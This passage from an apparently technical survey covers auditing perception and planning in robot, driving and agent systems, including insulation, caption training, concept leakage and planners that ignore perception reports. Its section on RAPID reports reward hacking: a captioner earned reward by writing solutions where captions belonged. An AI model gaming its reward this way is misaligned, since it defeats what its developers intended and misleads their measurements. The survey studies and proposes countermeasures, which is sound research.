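Other results are less clear. On the DROID benchmark, the insulated model scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and π0 scored 0.49 ± 0.09. On the long tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, the insulated model succeeded 85.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for OpenVLA-OFT. Adding ordinary image-and-text data to training also restored much of the ability to follow instructions, even without the stop-gradient.

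Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026), in *FineART*, varied insulation separately from subtask training, in which the model learns to predict the next step of a task in words. Each success rate in the table comes from 150 trials:

| | With subtask training | Without subtask training |
|---|---|---|
| With insulation | 28.0% | 26.0% |
| Without insulation | 24.7% | 17.3% |

The standard error of each figure is 3 to 4 percentage points, so insulation's 3.3-point advantage with subtask training could easily be chance. Its 8.7-point advantage without subtask training is more convincing, though still not decisive.

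All these results measure what robots did. A robot that follows instructions better may perceive the scene more accurately, or it may just use the instruction better. Neither team compared scene descriptions, so the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

### What insulation leaves in place

A stop-gradient changes only the backward pass, the calculation used to adjust the weights. With insulation, the instruction can therefore still affect π0's image tokens at run time.

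Insulation also removes only part of the backbone's action-related training. The loss on continuous movements no longer updates the backbone, but the loss on discrete action tokens still does, and both losses are computed from the same demonstrations. If those demonstrations mostly show robots fetching mugs, the backbone still learns which features of a scene matter for fetching mugs.

Subtask training goes further by applying a planning loss directly to the backbone, the network that processes the images. When Choghari and colleagues used it, 30% of each training batch taught the backbone to predict the next subtask from the images and the overall task. They did this in a model whose developers correctly describe it as insulated.

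Subtask training may also have helped the model connect words with places. In a test where the robot had to put a donut into the left, right or middle bin, success rose from 32% to 100% with subtask training. In all 17 failures without it, the robot chose the wrong bin. Neither model had insulation.

The result of an audit can also depend on where the auditor draws the boundary of perception. *LabVLA* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses insulation in a laboratory robot whose action generator is a separate network. The stop-gradient comes directly after the backbone, before a layer that converts the backbone's features into the action generator's format. The movement loss trains that layer, so the loss reaches perception only if the auditor counts the layer as part of perception.

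### A captioner rewarded for correct answers

A training signal can affect a perception module even if no gradient reaches it from the planner. *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a caption-then-reason system called RAPID. A VLM takes a picture and a question, usually about maths or science, and writes a caption and a draft solution. A separate reasoner then uses them to answer the question.

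Gou and colleagues compared plain captions, written without the question, with query-relevant captions, written by a model that was given the question and told not to answer it. Before any caption training, plain captions led to higher average accuracy across seven benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to the VLM's extensive practice at ordinary captioning.

They then trained the captioner by reinforcement learning. For each picture and question, it writes four captions, and a fixed reasoner tries to answer the question from each one. A caption earns a reward R of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The training makes each caption more or less likely according to its advantage:

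A = (R − average reward of the four) / (standard deviation of the four)

If only one caption leads to the correct answer, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. The reward doesn't depend on whether the caption is true, although a true one will usually help more.

After training, the system scored higher with query-relevant captions (53.2% on average) than with plain ones (51.1%), reversing the earlier order. The gain came mainly from three benchmarks, including WeMath (45.4% against 39.9%), while scores on the other four differed by less than half a point. Gou and colleagues suggest that the question helps the captioner learn which details matter. Rewards rose steadily for query-relevant captions but oscillated for plain ones.

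The table shows how the average changed as they added each part to Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| VLM alone | 42.0% |
| Separate reasoner added | 47.5% |
| Draft solutions also trained for correctness | 50.5% |
| Captions also rewarded, without a penalty | 52.2% |
| Penalty for missing captions added | 53.2% |

Separating the reasoner brought the largest gain. Caption training added 2.7 points, though this may be slightly inflated because Gou and colleagues chose which saved version of each model to report by its average score on the same seven benchmarks.

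The captions also seem to have become more useful in general. The improvement carried over to reasoners not used in training, so the captioner hadn't merely learnt a code that only one reasoner could use. When GPT-4o compared a smaller model's captions from before and after training, it also preferred the later ones. However, its instructions favoured details needed to answer the question, so a caption could win while leaving out everything else in the picture.

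The choice of reasoner affected how much the captioner reported. Training with the R1-7B reasoner produced captions averaging about 654 tokens, while training with the stronger Qwen3-8B produced captions averaging about 153 tokens and a lower final score. Gou and colleagues speculate that the stronger model could answer from short captions, so training rewarded captions that left out details.

### Solutions instead of captions

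Without the penalty, the captioner earned rewards by solving the problem itself and writing the solution where the caption should have been. This is **reward hacking**, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. The share of outputs that contained a valid caption fell rapidly.

Gou and colleagues responded by subtracting 0.1 from the reward when the answer was correct but the output contained no caption. That kept the share of valid captions above 95% for the first 150 steps. Such a small penalty can work because the formula compares captions within a group. If all four outputs lead to correct answers but one has no caption, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, and the output without a caption gets an advantage of −1.73. But if the other three lead to wrong answers, the rewards are 0.9, 0, 0 and 0, and the output without a caption gets +1.73. The penalty therefore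 discourages solutions without captions mostly on problems where a real caption also leads to the correct answer.

The captioner itself checked whether each output contained a caption. To test this check, Gou and colleagues reviewed 400 of the trained model's outputs by hand and found that 381 were valid captions. The check had wrongly rejected two of these and accepted five of the 19 invalid outputs. One of those five introduced a description of the image and then derived the circumference of a circle.

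Gou and colleagues counted a caption as valid even if it contained a solution, because a good description sometimes includes the answer, as when someone asks what time a clock shows. They also tried penalising any trace of a solution, and report that the average fell to 51.1%. That figure is doubtful because the paper prints the same seven benchmark scores for two unrelated experiments on caption length. Even if that figure is wrong, the caption in the finished system can carry a draft answer, which is a planning signal, to a reasoner that may treat it as an observation.

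### Extra information in concept scores

A numerical interface can hide the same problem. A **concept bottleneck model** first scores an image for concepts that people understand, such as "has a handle", and then uses only those scores to predict a label. The scores are supposed to explain the prediction, but in **concept leakage** they also carry information beyond the concepts they are named for.

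Suppose a robot uses "has a handle" to decide whether it can safely pick up an object. Half the objects have handles, and half of each kind are too hot to touch, which steam reveals in the image. The concept list says nothing about heat. During training, the model could learn these scores:

| Object | Score for "has a handle" |
|---|---|
| Handle, cool | 0.95 |
| Handle, hot | 0.85 |
| No handle, cool | 0.15 |
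| No handle, hot | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model is right about every handle, but the exact score also reveals whether the object is hot. If a person raised a hot mug's score from 0.85 to 0.95, thinking this only expressed more certainty that the mug has a handle, the robot would pick the mug up.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare three ways to train these models. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the scores of a finished concept model. In neither case do errors in the label change the concept model's weights. Joint training minimises

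λ × L_concepts + L_label

so errors in the label do change them. A small λ makes it cheap to distort the concepts for the sake of the label. In the experiments, raising λ reduced leakage but never to zero, and very high values could make the model learn the label poorly.

Their main measure, the concepts-task leakage score, compares the learnt score ĉ with the true concept c:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

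Here y is the label, I is mutual information and H(y) is the uncertainty about the label. In the handle example, the true concept contains no information about heat and the score contains all of it, so CTL is 1. A second measure, interconcept leakage, detects scores that contain too much information about each other.

Leakage may not show up in accuracy at all. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of 3D shapes, and both reached concept and label accuracy of 1.000. When the predicted concepts were replaced with the true ones, one model's label accuracy matched that of a predictor trained on true concepts, but the other's was 67 percentage points lower because its label predictor had come to rely on the leaked information. Across eight sets of experiments, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

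Researchers have proposed several other measures. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on the predicted concepts and another on the true ones, then measures how much better the first predicts the label. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues estimate the unintended information directly, but tested their measure mainly on synthetic data.

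These measures don't all detect the same thing. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counts any information outside the concept set as leakage. By that definition, a handle score that also encoded the wall's colour would leak even if the colour had no bearing on the label, in which case CTL would not detect it. An auditor needs a measure like CTL to find the influence of a training task, and the broader definition to find everything the interface carries.

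A low score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports CTL values from one training run of each of four designs. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, two variants about 0.1, and a design called ECBM only 0.002. ECBM predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concepts don't need to carry hidden information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such bypasses as a direct route for task information, and an auditor should do the same.

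### Auditing the training

For every group of perception weights, the auditor should record each loss that updated it at each stage of training, including stages before the current developer obtained the model. Ren and colleagues, for example, trained their backbone to predict action tokens before they attached the action generator, so a record of the insulated stage alone would omit that earlier training.

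The list should also include influences other than losses, such as rewards, the choice of training examples and the choice of which saved model to release. Ren and colleagues' simulator exports only successful demonstrations, so the model trains on scenes where the plan worked.

Such a list can also reveal unfair comparisons. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *From Seeing to Thinking* that training a VLM on perception before reasoning works better than mixing the two. But they trained the image encoder in the first case and disabled it in the second, so the training order may not explain the whole difference.

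To test whthe planning loss can change perception weights, the auditor runs a batch of training examples with every other loss switched off and calculates the gradient for each perception weight. A nonzero gradient means the planning loss can change that weight. The auditor should repeat this for each loss separately, because they can't tell from the total gradient which losses contributed to it.

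A zero gradient needs more careful checking, because the batch may have contained no examples that use the planning loss. A layer that starts at zero, like the one in iGVLM, also blocks the gradient at the first step and lets it through later. The auditor should test several batches and several saved versions of the model, then remove the stop-gradient and check that the gradient appears.

This test would miss the reasoner's influence on the captioner in RAPID. No gradient passes from the reasoner back to the captioner, because the caption is text and the reasoner is a separate model. But the reasoner's success enters the captioner's loss as a number, so the auditor also has to trace where the numbers in each loss come from.

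**Measure how far the features moved.** Ren and colleagues say that gradients from the movement loss make the backbone's visual and linguistic knowledge drift. To measure **feature drift**, the auditor runs the same images and prompt through the perception module as it was before and after joint training. One measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y contain the activations before and after, with one row per image patch and each column's average subtracted. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two sets differ only by a rotation or a change of scale.

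Any further training changes the features somewhat, so the auditor needs a comparison model trained for the same number of steps on perception data alone. CKA also averages over the whole set of patches and may barely change if the module loses only its ability to detect steam. Newly trained probes for individual objects, some relevant to the training tasks and some not, can show what the module gained or lost.

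Benchmark results suggest that such trade-offs happen. When Wu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on reasoning problems, its scores on two visual maths tests rose by 10.2 and 6.0 points, but its MMStar score fell by 1.6. After they added perception data, it scored 64.1 on MMStar, still just below the original 64.4, although its score on another perception test rose by 3 points.

The most direct way to test whether training goals affect a module's reports is to train two copies on the same images, one mostly for fetching mugs and the other mostly for fetching scissors, then give both the same new scenes and a neutral instruction. If the first copy reports more mugs, the training goals probably caused the difference. Each version needs several runs with different random seeds, because even copies trained with identical goals would differ a little. This needn't be expensive for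 a small module. Gou and colleagues put the cost of caption training for their 7-billion-parameter model at about $146, so ten similar runs would cost roughly $1,500.

**Auditors can check what the interface carries.** For numerical scores, they can calculate CTL on labelled scenes, then round each score to 0 or 1 before the planner receives it. If the robot does much worse with rounded scores, the planner was using the decimals, which may be legitimate measures of confidence or a hidden channel. For captions, people who don't know the question can mark any sentence that draws a conclusion instead of describing the scene. They should read the whole output, because the solutions that RAPID's check missed began like descriptions.

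## Testing whether plans follow what perception reports

Keeping goals out of perception does little good if the planner ignores what perception reports. A robot might correctly report that there is no mug on the counter, then plan to pick one up anyway. To check for this, an auditor can reverse the goal-swap test by holding the goal fixed, editing the report and comparing the plans.

### Editing the report

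Suppose the instruction is "fetch the mug", and the report lists a kettle, a ceramic jar, a mug behind the kettle and a plate by the sink. Before running the test, the auditor writes down how each edit should affect the plan:

| Edit to the report | What the plan should do |
|---|---|
| Remove the mug | Search elsewhere, or tell the user there is no mug |
| Move the mug to the table | Go to the table |
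| Rename the mug "cup" | Fetch the cup |
| Add a mug in front of the kettle | Take either mug, preferably the nearer one |
| Remove the plate | Stay the same |

The last edit is a control. If the planner uses the report, its plans should change far more often after the other edits than after this one.

The edit has to cover every copy of the information. If the auditor removes the mug from the object list but leaves "mug behind kettle" in the spatial relations, the planner receives contradictory evidence. A planner that also receives the camera image may be right to ignore an edited report, so it is best to start with the report as the planner's only source. When perception and planning share one network, there may be no report to edit, but the auditor can instead test the connection by knocking out attention from text to image.

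### Planning with absent objects

In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind on 12 language models. In their setup, perception turns an image into a list of objects, each with its current state and the states it could take. Perception receives only the image, so the task can't affect the list. A language model then uses the list and the task to generate goals for later components to carry out, such as putting the soap inside the washing machine.

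They started with prompts from an existing benchmark, which covers two household simulators called VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and created 2,574 samples with four kinds of mismatch:

- **Removal:** They deleted an object that the task needed from the scene description.
- **Renaming:** They replaced names in the scene description with synonyms, such as "washer" for "washing machine".
- **Unrelated scene:** They replaced all the objects with those from a different scene.
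- **Distractor:** They added an absent object to the task, such as a refrigerator in a laundry task. This edits the goal and leaves the report alone.

The table shows how often, in per cent, these absent objects appeared in the output of eight of the models in VirtualHome. For renaming, it shows how often a model went back to the old name.

| Model | Removal | Renaming | Unrelated scene | Distractor |
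|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 46.6 | 28.3 | 66.8 | 81.0 |
| Qwen-14B | 47.6 | 17.1 | 70.7 | 72.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7 | 21.8 | 60.1 | 21.0 |
| Mistral Large | 54.6 | 17.1 | 67.8 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.1 | 27.0 | 60.9 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5 | 36.6 | 40.1 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.9 | 7.8 | 61.9 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 7.2 | 20.1 | 0.0 |

The larger models mostly ignored distractors, but several used removed objects about as often as the small models did. A laundry plan can easily leave out a distractor such as a refrigerator, but there may be no way to plan the task without a washing machine.

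Rates were lower in BEHAVIOR, ranging from 3.3% to 28.8% for removal and from 0% to 25.7% for unrelated scenes. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to BEHAVIOR's instructions, which usually say which object goes where, whereas a VirtualHome task such as writing an email leaves the model to work out which objects it needs.

Renaming often causes a different kind of error. In one example, the scene contained a pail that the task called a bucket. The model put the detergent in the "pail" but placed the "bucket" next to the basin. It seems to have interpreted the scene correctly, but a program that looked up "bucket" would find nothing. An auditor should count such errors separately from plans that use objects the robot doesn't have.

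One of the models that wrote out their reasoning, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, was given a laundry task and a scene with only a table, a cupboard and a plate. It wrote that no washing machine was listed, then included one because the task implied it. The planner had treated the goal as evidence about the scene, so wishful seeing occurred there even though perception never received the goal. More reasoning doesn't necessarily prevent this. In unrelated scenes, Gemini 2.5 Flash used absent objects more often with its thinking mode on (61.9%) than off (47.1%).

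A plan can also avoid absent objects and still be wrong. With no washing machine in the scene, one model turned on the shower. Another wrote that there was no cat to pick up, then decided to pick up some clothes. For tasks with missing objects, Chakraborty and colleagues treat a refusal or an empty plan as the only correct response. Among outputs without absent objects, five of the larger models tested in VirtualHome refused or left the plan empty 17% to 74% of the time when the scene was unrelated to the task, but only 3% to 20% of the time when a needed object had been removed from the scene. This standard is a little strict, since a robot that finds no mug in the kitchen could reasonably look in another room.

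Telling a model exactly which objects were missing helped more than telling it only that its answer was inconsistent with the scene. In unrelated scenes, Qwen-14B's rate fell from 70.7% to 42.4% with the specific feedback and to 55.4% with the general feedback.

These models are old, and current planners may behave very differently. Chakraborty and colleagues also judged only the written goals, so they didn't measure what a robot would have done next.

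### Random and systematic misses

The 2026 noise test by Lim and colleagues used a newer planner, GPT-5.2. Their benchmark, PRISM, is short for Planning and Reasoning with Intent in Simulated Embodied Environments, and is separate from another framework called Prism. Besides success rates, they recorded how many actions and tokens the agent used with each kind of object list:

| Object list | Tasks completed | Actions per completed task | Tokens per task |
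|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 74.0% | 26.6 | 113,100 |
| 20% of objects dropped at random | 72.0% | 26.6 | 108,200 |
| 40% of objects dropped at random | 64.0% | 31.0 | 126,600 |
| Written by a VLM | 62.0% | 34.0 | 211,800 |

Unlike the models in HEAL, this planner couldn't use absent objects, because the software allows it to act only on objects in the current list. The test therefore measures how much a missing object hurts performance, but provides little evidence about whether a planner would follow the list if the software let it act on other objects.

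The agent could also recover, because moving closer let it find a dropped object again and it had a perfect inventory of what each room contained. Removing that inventory alone lowered success to 60.0%, so a poor object list might lower success much more for a robot without an inventory.

Lim and colleagues conclude that the VLM's errors were systematic, because it tended to miss objects that mattered to the task. For example, it might miss the refrigerator when the agent had to fill a container. This is plausible, since a VLM that fails to recognise a refrigerator from one position may fail again from the next. But the one-task gap between the VLM and the 40% condition is weak evidence that the errors were systematic. The success rates are also all multiples of 2%, which fits 50 tasks better than the 45 the paper describes.

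Even the 12-point drop from perfect lists is uncertain, since on 50 tasks it would be a net loss of six. An exact McNemar test would give p = 0.03 if the agent failed six tasks it had previously completed and gained none, but p = 0.07 if it lost seven and gained one. The increase in tokens is more striking, though some of it could come from running the VLM.

To test for systematic errors, the auditor needs to know how many objects the VLM missed. If it missed 15% and success fell to 62%, its errors were probably more harmful than random ones, but if it missed half, the number of misses alone might explain the result. The auditor could record the VLM's misses, then drop the same number of objects at random from perfect lists and compare success rates. A full VLM perception module might do worse than this one, because here the simulator matched each type of object the VLM named to the actual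 objects in view.

### Driving with blank cameras

A planner can score well while making little use of perception. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues trained a small network on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The network received only a driving command and the car's "ego status" (its speed, acceleration and heading), with no camera images. Its planned positions over the next three seconds were off by an average of 0.35 metres, compared with 0.46 metres for UniAD, which used cameras and ego status, and 0.37 metres for VAD, a network similar to UniAD.

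The car drives straight in 73.9% of nuScenes, so a planner can do well by continuing at its current speed. The test was also open-loop, so each prediction started from the human driver's true position and errors couldn't build up.

Li and colleagues then changed VAD's inputs one at a time:

| Change | Average planning error | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 45.5 |
| Blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.0 |
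| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 45.5 |
| Speed set to 100 m/s | 208 m | 45.5 |

The plans hardly changed when blank images made perception fail completely, but they became absurd when the speed input was false, even though perception worked as before. In a version of VAD without ego status, blank images increased the planning error from 1.25 to 4.33 metres. The network could use its cameras, but had learnt to rely on ego status when it was available. An auditor should therefore run the test with all the inputs the planner has in normal use.

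The choice of scenes also matters. When Li and colleagues trained a simpler planner to recognise the road map too, its collision rate rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on commands to go straight but fell from 2.25% to 0.78% on commands to turn. An average over mostly straight roads would hide the improvement on turns.

Ego status also entered the perception stage, a fact that was overlooked in earlier comparisons of these networks. UniAD and VAD both use the perception network BEVFormer, which adds ego status to its internal features before it processes the images. Removing it barely changed BEVFormer's detection score, from 51.7 to 51.5. But in versions whose planners had no direct access to ego status, removing it from perception raised the planning error from 0.72 to 1.25 metres for VAD and from 0.66 to 1.03 metres for UniAD.

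This path doesn't violate goal-independence, because the car's speed isn't a goal or a plan. But a planner can appear to depend on visual features when it is using the speed stored in them. An auditor who edits the speed has to change it in both places.

### Later driving results

Newer driving models have shown similar behavior. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested whether VLMs would check a stated speed against the images. Accurate stated speeds helped, with Qwen3-VL scoring 82.0% in classifying the car's current speed. With false ones, the models scored below a random baseline, and showing them five frames instead of one didn't help with this task. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) replaced the scene with a contradictory one, among other tests, and described the trained model's planning as "effectively visually inert".

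*GridDriver* (2026) edited the model's text while keeping the camera frames fixed. Deleting the sentence that explained the driving decision shortened the planned three-second path by an average of 0.10 metres, or 0.24 metres in a model without ego status. The sideways change was at most 0.01 metres. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence of what a plan depends on. The paper also warns that language can sometimes outweigh the images.

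Other systems depend heavily on their sensors. *AppleVLM* (2026) reports a driving score of 59.2 with all inputs, 29.8 without camera images and 2.6 with language alone. In *DriveAction* (2025), models chose driving actions most accurately when they had both visual and language information.

The type of test may explain part of the disagreement. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) damaged the images given to one driving model in several ways, such as replacing them with noise or shuffling the image tokens. Some changes had little effect and others significantly affected safety, but the pattern differed between open-loop tests and closed-loop tests, where the model's driving determines which images it receives next. The model's prompt also included three seconds of motion history, which could help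 it predict a recorded path without using the images. An auditor should therefore repeat report edits in a closed-loop simulator, where a planner that ignores an obstacle can hit it.

### Correction or disregard

A planner is sometimes right not to follow a perception report. If the report lists a mug but the robot's gripper closes on nothing, the planner should treat the report as possibly wrong.

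Zhou and Kong (2026), in *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion*, built a system to predict where another person thinks the camera wearer is. First, a VLM reports the other person's position and which way they are facing. A language model then works out whether the camera wearer is within that person's field of view. If not, the system's rules say it should ignore the visual evidence and use sound and the camera wearer's movements, because the other person couldn't have seen the camera wearer.

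The system was right 50.7% of the time, compared with 34.4% for a single VLM that did the whole task. This improvement doesn't show that its overrides were correct, because the rule depends on the VLM's report of which way the person is facing, and that report was right only 59.7% of the time. An error there could make the second stage discard useful evidence. The best result came without sound, and adding sound improved accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points when neither person could see the other. Most of the improvement over the single VLM probably came from splitting the task or from using a different model for the second stage.

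To tell correction from disregard, an auditor needs to count overrides of both true and false reports. Suppose two planners receive an object list and data from a depth sensor. The auditor adds a nonexistent object to 100 lists and leaves another 100 accurate, with these invented results:

| Planner | False lists overridden | Accurate lists overridden |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| B | 40 of 100 | 38 of 100 |

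Planner A overrides false lists ten times as often as accurate ones, while planner B seems to ignore both kinds. The planners would get the same rating in a test that used only false lists. The auditor can then remove the depth data. If planner A was using it to correct the lists, its 40 overrides of false lists should fall to about 4.

If they don't fall, the planner may be relying on general knowledge. It might reject a report of a refrigerator in a bathtub, and would usually be right. The accurate lists should therefore include some unusual scenes, such as a mug inside a refrigerator, to check that the planner doesn't reject everything unexpected.

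The auditor should also repeat the test under different goals. If the planner adds a missing mug only when asked for a mug, and missing scissors only when asked for scissors, the goal is causing the overrides. When a report includes a draft answer as well as a description, as RAPID's captions can, the auditor should edit the two separately to see which the planner follows.

Instead of overriding a report, a planner can request a new one from perception. The new report will at least come from sensor data, but naming the mug in the request would send perception the goal.

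## How goal-dependent perception affects reliability

Giving a perception module the goal can help it find what the planner needs, but it can also bias the module's output. Whether this makes the system more reliable depends largely on how the goal reaches the module and who else uses the output.

### Descriptions written for a question

*Prism* (Qiao, Duan and colleagues, 2024) compared generic and query-specific instructions by having 15 VLMs describe the same images under each. A separate language model, GPT-3.5, then answered questions about each image from the description alone. The generic instruction asked for the basic elements of the image. For the query-specific instruction, GPT-3.5 read the question and added a request for relevant details. Descriptions were limited to 512 tokens, so including irrelevant details left less room for relevant ones.

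All 15 VLMs had higher overall scores on MMStar with query-specific descriptions. GPT-4o's score rose from 48.4% to 54.5%, while the smallest gain was from 41.2% to 41.8%. The average gain across models was 5.4 points on questions about fine details and 2.9 points on questions about coarse features, which is consistent with guidance helping mainly with small things that a general description omits.

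Guidance sometimes hurt performance. One version of LLaVA-NeXT fell from 63.2% to 56.8% on coarse features, and Qiao and colleagues suggest that VLMs may have trouble understanding some of the specific instructions. Qiao and colleagues counted the language model's refusals to answer for lack of clues as perception failures, so part of the overall gain may come from fewer refusals.

Newer work suggests that a good general description can help a model answer questions about an image. In *Caption This, Reason That* (Weng, Webb and colleagues, 2025), VLMs captioned images in a separate conversation, without seeing the question, and then answered from their own captions. Models that struggled to reason directly over the images improved markedly. However, the captioning instruction asked for each object's category and location, the two properties the tests were about, so the captions weren't entirely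 goal-free. In RAPID, plain captions worked better than question-specific ones until training rewarded the captioner for helping the reasoner.

### Letting the planner ask

Aissi, Grislain and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM: Perception Reasoning Interleaved for Sequential Decision Making*, compared two ways of giving perception a goal. (Their system is unrelated to Lim and colleagues' benchmark of the same name.) At each step, their agent does the following:

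1. A VLM describes the camera image without knowing the goal.
2. A language model compares the description with the goal and asks about anything missing, in questions that begin "Do you see".
3. The VLM answers each question from the image.
4. The language model merges the description and the answers into one new description, then uses it to choose an action.

They tested this on ALFWorld, a simulator of household tasks such as heating an egg and putting it on the dining table. The table shows how often the agent succeeded with different kinds of perception:

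| What perception receives | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No goal | 69% |
| The goal, in the VLM's prompt | 64% |
| At most one question per step | 70% |
| At most three questions per step | 74% |
| As many questions as the planner chooses | 75% |
| Questions written by people | 77% |

The planner's questions improved performance by six points, while putting the goal directly in the VLM's prompt seems to have reduced it. With the goal in its prompt, the VLM sometimes described objects that weren't there, such as a CD on a table. The six-point gain amounts to only about eight of the 134 test episodes, so some of it could be due to chance.

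The harm from putting the goal in the prompt may also depend on the VLM. Aissi and colleagues compared descriptions with the simulator's account of each scene. With InternVL, descriptions written with the goal scored higher than plain ones on three of four quality measures, although the planner's questions still gave the best results.

In a larger navigation test of 2,349 episodes, the agent's success also depended on how the planner received the answers. An agent without questions reached its destination 32.1% of the time. Adding the questions and answers to the end of the description raised this to 35.5%, and merging them into a new description raised it to 46.1%.

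Asking questions more than doubled the agent's average time per task. Each step took 6.35 seconds with questions and 2.14 without. The average episode fell from 20.9 steps to 17.1, which the paper argues makes up for the slower steps, but multiplying steps by time per step gives about 109 seconds per episode with questions and 45 without.

Merging could also remove mention of a hazard. The language model is instructed to keep only confirmed information, leave out any uncertainty and be concise. If the first description mentions steam and every question is about an egg, the merged description may omit the steam. In one printed example, though, the merged description kept a fire extinguisher that was irrelevant to the route. Aissi and colleagues measured task success and overall description quality, neither of which shows how often merging removes hazards.

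### Questions that assume the answer

"Do you see a mug?" leaves room for "no", whereas "Is the mug to the left of the kettle?" assumes there is one. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, measured how much this matters when the scene contains a look-alike. One of their 258 photographs showed a newspaper but no magazine. They asked ten VLMs four kinds of question about each photograph:

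| Question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | 97.4% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | 77.8% |
| Where is a randomly chosen absent object? | 72.8% |
| Where is the magazine? | 43.5% |

The last two rows cover several kinds of question about position or size, and an answer could be correct only if it did not accept that the object was there. Accuracy fell by 34 points when the question asked about the absent look-alike's position or size instead of its presence. In these leading questions, accuracy fell by 29 points when a look-alike replaced a random object.

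Reasoning before answering lowered average accuracy on the last kind of question from 60.9% to 40.2% across the five models that Wang, Cui and colleagues tested with and without it. They suggest that the models treated weak visual evidence as support for the object in the question.

The scores depend on what counts as a magazine. The benchmark used Qwen3.5-Plus to choose the pairs of objects and to judge which look-alikes were absent. This may have given the model an advantage, and it had the best score without reasoning on the last kind of question, at 74.8%.

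These results may help explain why Aissi and colleagues' questions worked better than a goal in the prompt. Their VLM's answers had a precision of 0.91, which suggests that about 9% of the objects it reported weren't there. Replacing its answers to the human-written questions with correct ones left the success rate at 77%, so the agent could evidently tolerate that many errors. Look-alikes would probably cause more errors, since even the neutral question about the magazine got a wrong answer 22% of the time.

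Training can reduce the problem. Khayatan and colleagues fine-tuned VLMs to prefer answers that match the image over answers that accept a false assumption. They report fewer of these errors, with no loss on general visual tests.

A question about the scene can worsen a planner's choice by changing how it reads its instructions, even if the question is answered accurately. In the experiment where a partition hides the largest block from a director, Guo and colleagues also compared prompts with and without a question about which blocks the director could see. Including the question made six GPT models choose the hidden block 12 to 88 percentage points more often, even though they mostly listed the visible blocks correctly. Stating which blocks were visible, without asking, had a much smaller effect. A planner may therefore do better if it receives the perception module's answers as plain statements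 and chooses its action in a separate step.

### When an early mistake persists

Suppose the robot's perception module mistakes the ceramic jar for a mug at the first step. If the module describes the counter from scratch at the next step, it may correctly report a jar. But if the planner sends it the query "How full is the mug?", it may return "half full", which gives the planner a second report of a mug.

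A planner becomes overconfident if it treats reports that repeat its own assumptions as independent evidence. Suppose it starts with even odds that an object is a mug, and the perception module is four times as likely to report "mug" when the object is a mug as when it isn't. After three independent reports of "mug", the odds would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If the second and third reports only repeat an assumption in the planner's questions, the odds should still be 4 to 1, or 80%.

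Even when perception reports a correction, the planner may ignore it. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) call this **belief inertia** in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. In their example, an agent observes a knife on a table, then reasons that it still needs a knife and goes looking for one. Their agents received observations as text, so the failure didn't come from perception.

To track what an agent believed, they added a yes-or-no question q to its history h and compared the model's scores ℓ for the two answers:

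β = [ℓ_yes(h, q) − ℓ_no(h, q)] − [ℓ_yes(∅, q) − ℓ_no(∅, q)]

The second bracket uses an empty history, which removes any general tendency to answer "yes" to that question. The sign of β was then reversed whenever the correct answer was "no", so a positive value always meant a correct belief.

The researchers applied this to 100 cases in which an agent had ignored an observation. Before the agent acted, the value was close to zero. After acting but before receiving the result, the agent held a strong, incorrect belief, which the observation weakened only slightly. When the researchers added the true state of the environment to the history, the belief became correct and the agents succeeded much more often.

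Wang, Leong and colleagues then had agents write down what they expected, compare it with the observation and update a written summary of their beliefs. Prompting alone raised success rates by an average of 3.3 points, and training the agents to do this raised them by 10.4 points. In one test with DeepSeek V3.2, the method raised success from 47.6% to 49.8%, while asking the agent to reflect several times gave 46.3%. The researchers warn that updates may become unstable when observations are noisy or ambiguous. The method also can't correct the mistake about the jar if every observation comes from a question that assumes a mug.

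The problem may be worse for agents that work from images. *Theory of Space* (2026) tested whether models could build up a map of their surroundings, and GPT-5.2's score fell from 57.1 to 46.0 when it had to decide what to look at. It also reports that models failed to replace outdated beliefs when the scene changed, and that this failure was particularly severe for those using vision. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, in which an agent's beliefs drift from the true state and its actions become repetitive or uninformative. If that agent also directs perception, it may never get the observations that could correct its beliefs.

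### Two channels that miss the same hazard

Engineers often add a second perception channel to catch what the first one misses. The second channel helps less when both miss the same things.

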